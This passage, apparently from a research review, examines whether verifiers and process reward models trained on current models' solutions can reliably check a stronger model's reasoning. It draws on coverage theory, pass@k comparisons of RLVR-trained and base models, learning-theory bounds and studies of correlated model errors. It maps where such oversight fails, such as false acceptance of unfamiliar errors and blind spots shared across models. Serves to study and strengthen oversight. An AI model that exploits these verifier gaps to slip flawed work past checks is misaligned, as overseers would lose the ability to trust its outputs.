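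But using such a scorer assumes that a verifier can recognise a stronger model's strategy, which is the claim in question. Checking whether each step is valid wouldn't be enough, since many of the steps the scorer has to reject may be true but useless. OmegaPRM's tree search doesn't solve this problem either, because it scores a step by whether the model can finish from there. After the first right step in this example, the model would finish correctly about once in ten million attempts.

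An imperfect scorer could still help a great deal. If it passes every right step and 5% of the wrong ones, about 69% of the steps it passes are right, and all eight are right in about 5% of runs. About 60 runs would then give a 95% chance of at least one good solution, though someone would still have to pick it out. But if the scorer always rejects one of the eight right steps because it looks unfamiliar, the search never gets past that step. False rejection can therefore be the worse failure when the aim is to find new strategies, even though false acceptance usually does more harm when a verifier checks finished work.

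The formula applies equally to a stronger model's errors, but these are harder to find among the samples. If the collector knows the final answer, a program can pick out the rare correct solution with little effort. A rare error usually leads to a wrong answer, just as thousands of ordinary errors do, so someone has to read the steps to find it.

### The coverage profile

A collector would also like to know how much of a stronger model's output a weaker one can reach on a given budget. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that suits this purpose, the coverage profile. They use it to study how pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, prepares it for later stages. Applied to a stronger model *s* and a weaker model *w*, it is

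Cov(*N*) = P[ *s*(*y*|*x*) / *w*(*y*|*x*) ≥ *N* ],

where *x* is a problem and *y* is a solution drawn from the stronger model. In words, it is the share of the stronger model's solutions that the stronger model is at least *N* times as likely to write as the weaker one. Despite the name, a low value means good coverage.

Suppose the stronger model solves a problem by a familiar strategy 70% of the time and by the eight-step strategy 30% of the time. The weaker model uses the familiar strategy 35% of the time and the eight-step one with probability 10⁻⁸. If we treat each strategy as a single output, the ratios are 2 and 30 million. Cov(1,000) is therefore 0.3, and the profile stays at 0.3 until *N* passes 30 million, then drops to zero.

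Chen, Huang and colleagues relate the profile to best-of-*N* sampling, which draws *N* solutions and keeps the one with the highest reward. They prove a result in each direction, stated here for rewards between 0 and 1.

- **Good coverage is enough.** If Cov(*M*) is at most ½, the best of *N* ≥ 2*M* ln(1/ε) solutions from the weaker model has an expected reward within Cov(*M*) + ε of the stronger model's.
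- **Good coverage is necessary in the worst case.** For any *N* of at least 2, there is a reward on which the best of *N* solutions from the weaker model falls short of the stronger model by at least ½Cov(2*N*).

In the example, with *M* = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, about 9,200 samples guarantee a shortfall of no more than 0.31. With only 1,000 samples, there is at least one reward for which the shortfall is at least 0.15. That reward goes only to solutions that the weaker model hardly ever writes. It would be an odd choice for someone who just wants the right answer, since the familiar strategy would do, but it suits someone collecting unfamiliar reasoning quite well. The guarantee also assumes that the best solution is picked by its true reward, so it needs a perfect judge of solutions, much as the step search needed a perfect judge of steps.

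The paper also has a chain rule, which implies that the number of samples needed multiplies across generations of models. If reaching each generation from the one before takes a thousand samples, reaching two generations ahead may take roughly a million. This favours labelling fresh solutions at each release over trying to anticipate those of a much later model.

It is less clear how the required *N* depends on the length of a solution. In one of the paper's bounds, it grows exponentially with the KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that generally increases as texts get longer. Yet when Chen, Huang and colleagues trained small models to find paths through graphs, longer paths increased the divergence without worsening the coverage profile. However, those models were trained on paths from the same source they were tested against, whereas a weaker model has not been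 trained on its successor's solutions.

### Comparing trained models with their own base

Most experiments use a simpler measure, pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and pass@*k* averages this over all problems.

Most of the experiments concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards a model for correct final answers or for code that passes tests. The trained model stands in for the stronger model, and its base model for the weaker one. If the base model can solve the same problems given enough attempts, someone sampling it before the training might have found the trained model's successful reasoning.

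Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that sampling a base model many times can largely recover the reasoning of a stronger version trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They compared base and trained models on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

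Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME, an American competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 8,192 times would have a more than 99.9% chance of giving the right answer at least once. Guessing probably helps base models more, because their answers tend to vary more.

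Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had answered correctly. On AIME 2024, it did so for five of six, excluding one unclear case. The code results followed the same pattern as the mathematics results, and passing a full set of code tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

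On harder problems, models may still reach correct answers by luck. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined very hard problems that had made models worse when used for training, and found that the rewarded answers often came from shortcuts or flawed reasoning. In one case, a model answered a geometry problem with "40" and no working. Such a sample would give a collector a correct answer but no new strategy.

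*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues on a small scale. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter base model got wrong with its default answer and the trained model got right, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) nearly matches RLVR on a single attempt, without any training, by sampling from a "power distribution". This distribution raises the probability of each whole text to a power, and so favours texts to which the base model already gives high probability. The compute needed to reach a solution therefore depends on the sampling method as well as the model. Sampling from the power distribution makes rare strategies rarer, so it would not help a collector who wants the eight-step strategy.

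Wu, Xuan and colleagues allowed many more attempts per question, up to 16,384 on some tasks, and tracked each question separately. They mainly studied ProRL, a form of prolonged reinforcement learning whose developers had concluded that long enough training does let a model solve new kinds of problem. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, but failed 175 that the base model had solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version solved 96% of questions in one attempt and the base model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both reached 100%. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%.

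Some of the 175 losses, particularly among the 62 in mathematics, may be lucky guesses that the trained model no longer makes. The 48 gains, 39 of them outside mathematics, matter more here because they show a limit to what the base model can solve, even with thousands of attempts.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that reinforcement learning can make good solutions harder to sample even when luck plays no part. They construct a problem on which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best response. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, first lowers the probability of that response to almost zero, even as the average reward rises. The probability then takes exponentially many training steps to recover. A trained model therefore isn't always a better source of examples than its base, so it would be sensible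 for a collector to sample both.

### When training goes beyond the base model

Huang and colleagues also show that training can avoid this collapse by regularly resetting its reference, the earlier version of the model that it has to stay close to, as ProRL does. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that the length of training also matters. They calculate that the expected change to a token's score is proportional to its current probability. Early training therefore strengthens good options that are already likely and barely changes a better but rarer one. Once a likely option's probability nears 1, its growth slows, and the rarer option can become more likely. On this account, short training narrows what a model can solve, and long training may widen it if the model sometimes samples the better option. The calculation mostly treats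 a single token.

Several experiments report gains on problems that the base model seemed unable to solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of a family of synthetic puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. The training may have extended the model's abilities, but 128 failures on a puzzle are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 2% on that puzzle before training.

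In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) used larger budgets. They argue that mathematics and code favour the base model because its pretraining data is full of both. They therefore trained a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to find paths through pictures of mazes. The table shows the share of test mazes each model solved.

| Steps in the path | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 512 attempts | Trained, 512 attempts | Base, 1,024 attempts | Trained, 1,024 attempts |
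|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 29.9% | 16.9% | 100% | 17.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 7.6% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 40.8% | 0% | 41.0% |
| 7 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 13.9% | 0% | 14.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The training mazes had at most five steps, so the results at six and seven steps also go beyond the training examples. Shen and colleagues conclude that valid paths were effectively absent from the base model and that no amount of sampling would have recovered them.

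That conclusion is too strong. A five-step path consists of five moves, each in one of four directions, so a program choosing moves at random would match it once in 1,024 tries on average, and would have a 63% chance of matching it at least once in 1,024 attempts. The base model did worse than random guessing, which suggests that it is strongly biased towards wrong paths. Random guessing would have covered these mazes with little compute. It wouldn't work for long mathematical arguments, but the maze result still shows that one model's failures are a poor guide to what other methods of collection could find.

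The reward also matters here because it gave partial credit for every correct move before the first mistake. The answer key thus did the same job as the perfect step scorer in the eight-step example, so reinforcement learning could build up a path that the base model never completed. Nobody has such an answer key for an undiscovered strategy.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of outside help, a teacher's solutions to problems near the limit of a model's ability. Common forms of RLVR compare several attempts at the same problem, so a model learns nothing from the reward when every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues sampled the model up to 256 times per problem to find its limit, trained it on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then continued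 with reinforcement learning.

This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had never solved a problem, 226 became solvable. The totals imply that in 38 other cases, a problem the base model had solved was no longer solved. Some of the failures may reflect the test conditions more than the models' abilities. For instance, Qwen3-8B solved only 23.3% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, while the older Qwen2.5-7B solved 40.0%.

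The results for ordinary RLVR also varied widely around their average. It raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for Llama-3.1-8B. So whether reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend a good deal on the model, and it is probably too early for a general conclusion.

A few dozen solutions from outside were enough to bring many problems within the generator's reach, which is encouraging for targeted collection. A collector might do better to teach the generator a new strategy and then sample from it than to wait for the strategy to appear, though someone has to supply the strategy first.

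In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models without a teacher's solutions. They trained the models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five operations. A base model had failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the success rate was at least 12.5% on 22.6% of those problems, and it averaged about 60% across that 22.6%.

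Their explanation is that small improvements multiply. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the chain 0.24% of the time, but if training raises the rate per step to 70%, it succeeds 16.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability. By the same arithmetic, though, the untrained model would have had a 95% chance of solving the problem in about 1,200 attempts, and 128 attempts were too few to find the solution.

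This helps process supervision in particular. If a stronger model is better because it carries out familiar steps more reliably, a verifier that judges one step at a time may never have to judge an unfamiliar one. The current model can then supply examples of every step, even if it almost never completes the solution.

### From a base model to a new successor

A model and its RLVR-trained version share the same pretraining, whereas a successor may have new pretraining data, a different design and more knowledge. Yue and colleagues' closest comparison is a test of distillation, which trains one model on another's solutions. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Unlike the RLVR-trained models, it scored well above its base model across the range of *k* they tested. Training on the stronger model's reasoning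 had evidently let it solve problems that the base model couldn't solve in the same number of attempts.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues looked at the gap more directly by measuring how well ProRL's base model predicted the reasoning of a separately trained model, Claude Sonnet 4. They used perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty and rises as the text becomes less expected. On olympiad questions that the base model solved and ProRL didn't, Claude's reasoning had a perplexity of 1.51. On questions that neither solved, it was 5.98. The figures for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were lower, at 1.17 and 1.62, but the base model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and so had already learned from that model's solutions.

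These figures can't be converted into a number of samples. At a perplexity of 1.51, the base model has about a 10⁻¹⁷⁹ chance of sampling a 1,000-token solution of Claude's word for word. Yet it solved those same questions within a few thousand attempts, because other wordings or routes also led to the answer. The higher perplexity on unsolved questions suggests that a stronger model's reasoning is hardest to anticipate where the weaker model fails, although unusual wording could raise perplexity just as unusual ideas could.

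A better test would sort a new model's solutions by strategy and count how many samples an older model needs to produce each strategy. It would also have to do this for mistakes, because pass@*k* counts only successes, and two models with identical scores could make quite different errors. The older model might match the new model's correct answers within a thousand attempts but never make a false step that the new model makes one time in ten.

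## What learning theory proves about verifiers facing unfamiliar reasoning

If sampling a current generator can't supply all of a stronger model's reasoning, a verifier trained on those samples will have to judge some reasoning unlike its training data. According to Premise 3, it will be unreliable there. Learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule learned from examples works on new cases, supports this premise for some kinds of verifier but not for others.

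### How much the error can grow

Let *C* be the largest factor by which a new generator is more likely than the old one to write any particular output. Then

error rate on the new generator ≤ *C* × error rate on the old one.

This holds because the error rate is the total probability of the outputs the verifier misjudges, and no output is more than *C* times as likely under the new generator as under the old one. If a verifier is wrong on 2% of the old generator's outputs and *C* is 10, it is wrong on at most 20% of the new one's. Once *C* reaches 50, the bound is 100%, which makes it useless.

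*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) proves the bound for classifiers in general. It assumes that an output's correct label doesn't depend on where the output came from, which is reasonable when the outputs are proofs, and that the old distribution gives some probability to everything the new one produces. If no finite *C* exists, there is no guarantee, because the verifier may misjudge outputs that were too rare under the old distribution to affect its score.

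For whole solutions, *C* can be very large even when the generators are similar. If the new generator is 10% more likely to write each token of a 100-token solution, the ratio for that solution is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000.

Coverage gives a more forgiving bound. For any *N*, the verifier's error rate on the new generator's solutions is at most *N* times its error rate on the old generator's, plus the share of the new generator's solutions that it was more than *N* times as likely to write as the old one was. In the earlier coverage example, the stronger model was twice as likely as the weaker one to use the familiar strategy, and it used the eight-step strategy 30% of the time. If the verifier is wrong on 2% of the weaker model's solutions, then with *N* = 2 it is wrong on at most 4% + 30%, or 34%, of the stronger model's. The bound includes the full 30% because the old data provide no guarantee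 about the eight-step strategy, but the verifier could still judge every one of those solutions correctly.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) uses the ratio for single steps to bound the error of a learned reward model that adds up step scores over a solution of *H* steps. Moving to a new generator multiplies the average squared error by at most about *H*³ times the largest ratio for any pair of a state and a next step. Using single-step ratios helps a lot when many routes lead to the same state, as in a board game. In a chain of thought, though, the state is normally everything written so far, so the ratio at the last step is the ratio for the whole solution and the advantage disappears. The advantage would return only if a verifier could judge a step from a short summary of what the solution had established.

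Developers who knew *C* could prepare for the shift. With *C* = 10, a verifier that is wrong on 0.1% of the old generator's outputs is wrong on at most 1% of the new one's. Pagnoni and colleagues conclude that learning under such a shift needs only moderately more examples than ordinary learning. But nobody can compute *C* for a model that doesn't exist yet. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a family of problems in which no amount of labelled data from the old distribution makes up for having no sample from the new one. It also gives an example in which two distributions have the same correct labels and are close by a standard measure, yet the best classifier for the first fails completely on the second.

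The sample from the new distribution may not need labels. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that in some settings most of the data can be unlabelled examples from the new distribution, with no more labels than usual required from the old one. For process supervision, this would mean collecting a new model's solutions without paying anyone to label them. They also prove that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, which matters here because the range of possible solutions is vast. Pagnoni and colleagues object to reading too much into a hardness result of this type, because the construction behind it is hard to learn even without a shift in distribution.

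### Rejecting errors that nobody has sampled

In their 2025 paper, Balcan and colleagues drop the ratios and change what the verifier has to learn. Simple verification, their weakest goal, uses a random sample of solutions, each labelled with its first wrong step or as correct throughout. The learner picks any candidate verifier that makes no mistakes on the sample. If there are |*H*| candidates and one of them is perfect, then

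*m* = (1/ε) × (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

solutions are enough for an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

With a million candidates, 1% error and 95% confidence, *m* is about 1,700. A candidate that is wrong at least 1% of the time has a probability of at most 0.99ᵐ of getting through *m* solutions without a mistake. There are at most a million such candidates, and a million times 0.99ᵐ falls below 5% when *m* reaches about 1,700. A trillion candidates would need only about 3,100 solutions. This guarantee covers only solutions from the training distribution, so premise 3 is essentially correct for simple verification.

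Trustable verification replaces the random sample with a gold-standard reasoner, a source that supplies every correct solution to each training problem. It suits problems with only a few correct solutions. Anything that departs from those solutions counts as wrong, so a program can generate the negative examples by going to each point in a correct solution and attaching every other possible next step. The same formula now gives the number of problems the learner needs, about 1,700. With 95% probability, the chosen verifier then makes no mistakes on at least 99% of new problems, meaning that it accepts every gold-standard solution and rejects every other sequence of steps, whichever model wrote it.

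This guarantee covers a stronger model's errors because every faulty solution has a first step where it departs from every correct solution, and the negative examples include every such step. A program would therefore produce the infinite-sum mistake as a negative example for that problem even if no current model had ever made it. So soundness against new errors doesn't require sampling them from any generator, which contradicts the simplest reading of premise 3.

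The verifier protects against new errors by rejecting everything the gold standard omits, so it also has to reject correct solutions that aren't in it. If the gold standard for the knockout tournament contained only the round-by-round count, the verifier would have to reject the argument that 99 players must lose.

A verifier this strict can also be used to solve problems. When each problem has one gold-standard solution and there are few possible steps, anyone with the verifier could find the solution by trying possible steps until the verifier accepts one, then repeating this for the next step. Balcan and colleagues show that, in this case, learning to verify is equivalent to learning to generate. Such a verifier would be of little use for supervising a model that solves problems its builders can't.

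The equivalence fails if the set of steps is large, or if the verifier only has to reject wrong solutions once they are finished, rather than stop at the first bad step. One example is a logical formula satisfied by exactly one assignment of true and false values. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find the satisfying assignment for every such formula. A verifier can therefore be reliable on solutions it could not have found.

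### The price of accepting new solutions

Most problems have too many correct solutions to list. In a third setting, Balcan and colleagues give the learner one random correct solution per problem and no wrong ones. The verifier must never accept a faulty solution, and on most problems it must accept most of the correct ones.

Their algorithm keeps every candidate that accepts all the solutions seen so far, and it accepts a new solution only if every remaining candidate does. The perfect verifier always remains, so no faulty solution can pass. But the number of examples now grows with |*H*| instead of its logarithm. For a million candidates, their bound comes to about 140 million solutions for the verifier to accept at least half of the correct solutions on 99% of problems, again with 95% confidence.

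In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this growth. Suppose all possible solutions to one problem fall into a million groups of equal size, and every solution is correct except those in one unknown group. Each candidate verifier rejects a different group. After 250,000 correct solutions, at least 750,000 groups remain unseen, and any of them could be the bad one. A verifier that accepts half of the correct solutions must accept at least 250,000 unseen groups, so it has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting the bad one.

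Much of this difficulty comes from requiring that the verifier never accept a faulty solution. If all the solutions were equally likely, a verifier that accepted everything would be wrong only once in a million, which is excellent by the standard of simple verification. It would make more errors if a new generator produced the faulty solutions more often.

The example is also deliberately unstructured, unlike mathematics, in that a correct solution from one group gives no information about the others. Balcan and colleagues show that the number of training examples needed becomes logarithmic again when the class of candidate verifiers is intersection-closed, meaning that for any two verifiers in the class, the class also contains one that accepts exactly what both accept.

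Suppose there are 20 possible rules of inference, and each subset of them has one candidate verifier, which accepts only solutions that use rules from that subset. There are then 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million, but the algorithm only has to note which rules appear in correct solutions. It would therefore need only a few thousand solutions, instead of 140 million.

This verifier accepts any plan, however surprising, whose steps all use rules it has seen, but it rejects valid rules it hasn't seen. For this verifier, premise 3 is true only in the sense that each inference has to be of a familiar kind. The theorem doesn't address whether a neural PRM learns anything resembling a list of rules, which is an empirical question.

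### Verifiers that keep learning

In the 2026 paper, Balcan and colleagues study a verifier that, unlike those described so far, keeps learning while it is in use. It receives problems and solutions in any order and from any source, and after each verdict an expert reveals the first wrong step. The theory limits the verifier's total number of mistakes without assuming anything about which generator wrote the solutions.

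A verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a verifier that starts with a million candidates makes at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs, though some of these may be false acceptances. A verifier that must never falsely accept has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. In the worst case it makes 999,999 mistakes, all of them false rejections.

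Balcan and colleagues connect these extremes with a soundness budget, the number of false acceptances the verifier may make. The table shows the limits their formula gives for any class of a million candidates.

| False acceptances allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

In the example with a million groups, allowing one false acceptance reduces the maximum number of mistakes from 999,999 to one, because the first false acceptance reveals the bad group. For some classes, the reduction is even larger. If developers weight mistakes by severity, ruling out false acceptances entirely is worthwhile in this example only when a false acceptance is at least 999,999 times as bad as a false rejection.

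For some other classes, such as the 20 rules of inference, a verifier can avoid false acceptances entirely without making more mistakes overall. But Balcan and colleagues describe a geometric class in *d* dimensions for which a verifier allowed at most *d* − 2 false acceptances can make endless false rejections, while one allowed *d* − 1 can limit its total mistakes to *d* − 1. So how cautious a verifier should be with unfamiliar steps depends on the class.

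These results strengthen the case for updating a verifier, because the verifier will make only a limited number of mistakes on a new generator's reasoning, however strange that reasoning is. But it may well be wrong the first time it checks a new kind of step, and it improves only if the expert can recognise the mistake.

### Interactive and offline training

Even without a stronger model, a verifier's mistakes can also lead to unfamiliar reasoning, because many generators revise their work in response to its verdicts. Balcan and colleagues therefore compare two ways of training a verifier. In interactive training, the generator responds to the verdicts of the verifier being trained, and an expert labels the resulting steps. In offline training, which they call behaviour cloning, the verifier learns only from records of the generator working with a perfect verifier.

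The proof uses a generator that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step. After that, half of the time it proposes one particular wrong step, which otherwise almost never appears among a huge number of correct ones. The offline records come from a perfect verifier, which never rejects a correct step, so they are unlikely to contain the wrong one. If the learned verifier rejects most of the steps it hasn't seen, nearly all of those it rejects will be correct. If it accepts them, a false rejection elsewhere may prompt the generator to propose the wrong step, which the verifier will probably accept.

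The gap depends on the class's VC dimension *d*, a measure of how many different patterns of verdicts its candidates can produce. After *m* training interactions, offline training leaves either a false rejection rate that more data won't reduce or a false acceptance rate of order *d*/*m*. Interactive training reduces false acceptance to about 1/*m* and false rejection to about *d*/*m*, ignoring logarithmic factors. To reach the same false acceptance rate, offline training can therefore need about *d* times as much data.

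The generator in this proof is contrived, but real generators commonly revise a step after a verifier rejects it. PRM800K is closer to offline training, since its generator wrote whole solutions without receiving any verdicts. DeepSeekMath-V2 and the adversarial games are closer to interactive training, because the verifier's verdicts shape the next round of examples.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that interactive training can produce a verifier that makes weak generators far more reliable. The generators propose steps, the verifier filters them, and the system outputs "I don't know" if it gets stuck. The limit on wrong solutions depends on the verifier's false acceptances, while its false rejections mostly lead to more "I don't know" answers. The guarantee covers the generators used in training, including how they respond when a step is rejected, but not a successor model.

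Stored solutions can replace the expert if the data contain every correct solution to each training problem, because a program can then label any proposed step by looking it up. The training is still interactive, and as in trustable verification, any correct solution missing from the data counts as wrong.

### How well the assumptions hold

Most of these figures assume a limited list of candidate verifiers. A PRM with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each could be any of 2¹¹²,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ verifiers, for which the formula for simple verification gives about 7.8 trillion labelled solutions. PRM800K has 75,000, and training on it still produced a useful verifier, so the formula greatly overstates how many PRMs need, probably because pretraining has already made sensible verifiers more likely. A bound this loose can't show whether a PRM will succeed or fail on a stronger model's reasoning. The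 figures are more relevant to choosing a verifier from a fixed set of language models, which the 2025 paper gives as an example.

Trustable verification also needs a finite set of possible steps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible steps of exactly 20 tokens, so no program could write out all the negative examples. A practical version would have to sample them, and whoever chose which wrong steps to sample could again leave out the errors of stronger models.

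The most doubtful assumption for this purpose is that one of the candidates is perfect. Without it, Balcan and colleagues' 2025 results guarantee only an error rate within ε of the best candidate's, and the number of solutions needed for simple verification grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the case with a million candidates, that means about 350,000 solutions instead of 1,700. The best candidate on current models' solutions may also not be the best on a stronger model's. The strict algorithm also loses its guarantee against accepting faulty solutions, because that guarantee relied on the perfect candidate to reject them. The 2026 paper leaves the case without a perfect candidate as an open question.

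Both papers also assume that a verifier can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. This assumption is harder to defend for a line such as "the remaining cases are similar", because checking it means doing work the solution leaves out. The theorems are about yes-or-no verdicts on validity, whereas many PRMs estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct one.

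A trustable verifier works for any generator, but only on problems from the same distribution as its training problems, and its guarantee allows it to fail on 1% of them. If hard problems make up that 1%, the verifier could fail on all of them and still meet the guarantee, so it could be wrong every time for people who use a stronger model only on hard problems. The limits on mistakes for a verifier that keeps learning avoid this weakness because they hold for any sequence of problems. However, the guarantee for improving weak generators also assumes a fixed distribution of problems.

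## Whether weak and strong models fail on the same questions

The bounds from learning theory depend on how far a new generator departs from the old one, which can only be measured from data. A rough way to estimate it is to give weaker and stronger models the same test and compare their mistakes question by question. If the stronger models fail only on questions that the weaker ones also fail, labellers can at least find wrong solutions to those questions today.

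### How alike models' mistakes are

The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. On four-option questions, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards. On HELM, where 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, the average was 42%. The rate expected by chance there was only 12.7%, because most of the questions had ten options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

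Agreement over all questions, right and wrong, would make any two good models look alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a chance-adjusted similarity called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew an answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair. For two models at 90% on four-option questions, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓, or about 0.813. If their observed agreement is 0.88, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

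Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

This may be partly because good models rule out implausible options. If two models both eliminate the same two of the three wrong options, they must choose the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, whatever their reasoning. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure accounts for some wrong answers being closer to correct than others.

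In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already resolved. Each model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models, and leaving out questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data barely changed the average correlation. Spiro contrasts this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

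These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters each pick a probability at random between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. The shared outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to each error and each guess contributes 1/12, so the errors correlate at (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75, even though the forecasts are unrelated. The human figures may also not be comparable, if they come from a different type of estimate. The direction of the errors is clearer evidence of a shared fault, since all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

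### Nesting

The argument about process supervision depends on a different property, nesting, which is the share of the stronger model's errors that the weaker model also makes. Suppose a weaker model gets 60 of 100 questions right and a stronger one gets 90. If their errors are fully nested, the weaker model also fails on all ten questions the stronger model gets wrong, and nesting is 100%. If their errors are independent, the weaker model fails on four of those ten, matching its overall error rate, and nesting is 40%. A nesting figure therefore means little without the weaker model's error rate for comparison.

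How often two models choose the same wrong option when both err doesn't measure how many of the stronger model's errors are new, because it leaves out the questions that only the stronger model gets wrong. If the two models shared just one failure and chose the same option, agreement would be 100% even though nine of the stronger model's ten errors were new. CAPA, in contrast, can be low even when the weaker model fails on every question the stronger one gets wrong. If both models were fully confident and always chose the same wrong option on those questions, CAPA would still be only about 0.33, because the weaker model also fails on 30 questions that the stronger one gets right.

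For the same reason, similar errors among strong contemporaries do not show that older models make those errors too. Suppose that several new models all wrongly swap the order of infinite sums, and no older model gets far enough to try. The new models' errors would match perfectly, but nesting would be zero. The trend that Goel and colleagues report comes only from comparisons within an accuracy group, so it gives no evidence about pairs of weak and strong models.

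The regression by Kim and colleagues includes pairs of weak and strong models. For two models from different companies on HELM, it predicts the same wrong answer on 74% of the questions both get wrong if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The prediction falls to 58% if one model is one standard deviation above average and the other is one below.

If new models released around the same time make similar mistakes, labelling one model's mistakes could still help developers prepare a verifier for the others.

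### Estimates across size and generation

Several papers don't report nesting but contain enough data to calculate it. Goel and colleagues' study of weak-to-strong training paired models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with models of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. After training on correct labels, the stronger models were wrong on 13.7% of questions on average. The weaker models answered some of these correctly, amounting to 2.9% of all questions, so nesting was about 79%.

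*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new releases of five small open-weight models. Qwen3 got about 1,690 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and its predecessor, Qwen2.5, had answered 365 of those correctly. Qwen2.5 had therefore also failed about 78% of the questions that Qwen3 failed. If the two models' errors were independent, the overlap would still have been 59%, because that was Qwen2.5's error rate on the whole set.

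*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) has the most relevant comparison for mathematics. It compares Llama-3.3-70B with Nemotron Super, a reasoning model derived from it, using 30 answers from each to every MATH-500 problem. Llama was right 76.2% of the time and Super 96.1%. Super did better on 231 problems and worse on 20. Super was wrong 3.9% of the time, and when answers to the same problem were paired at random, both models were wrong 3.1% of the time. Nesting, the share of Super's errors that Llama also made, was therefore about 80%.

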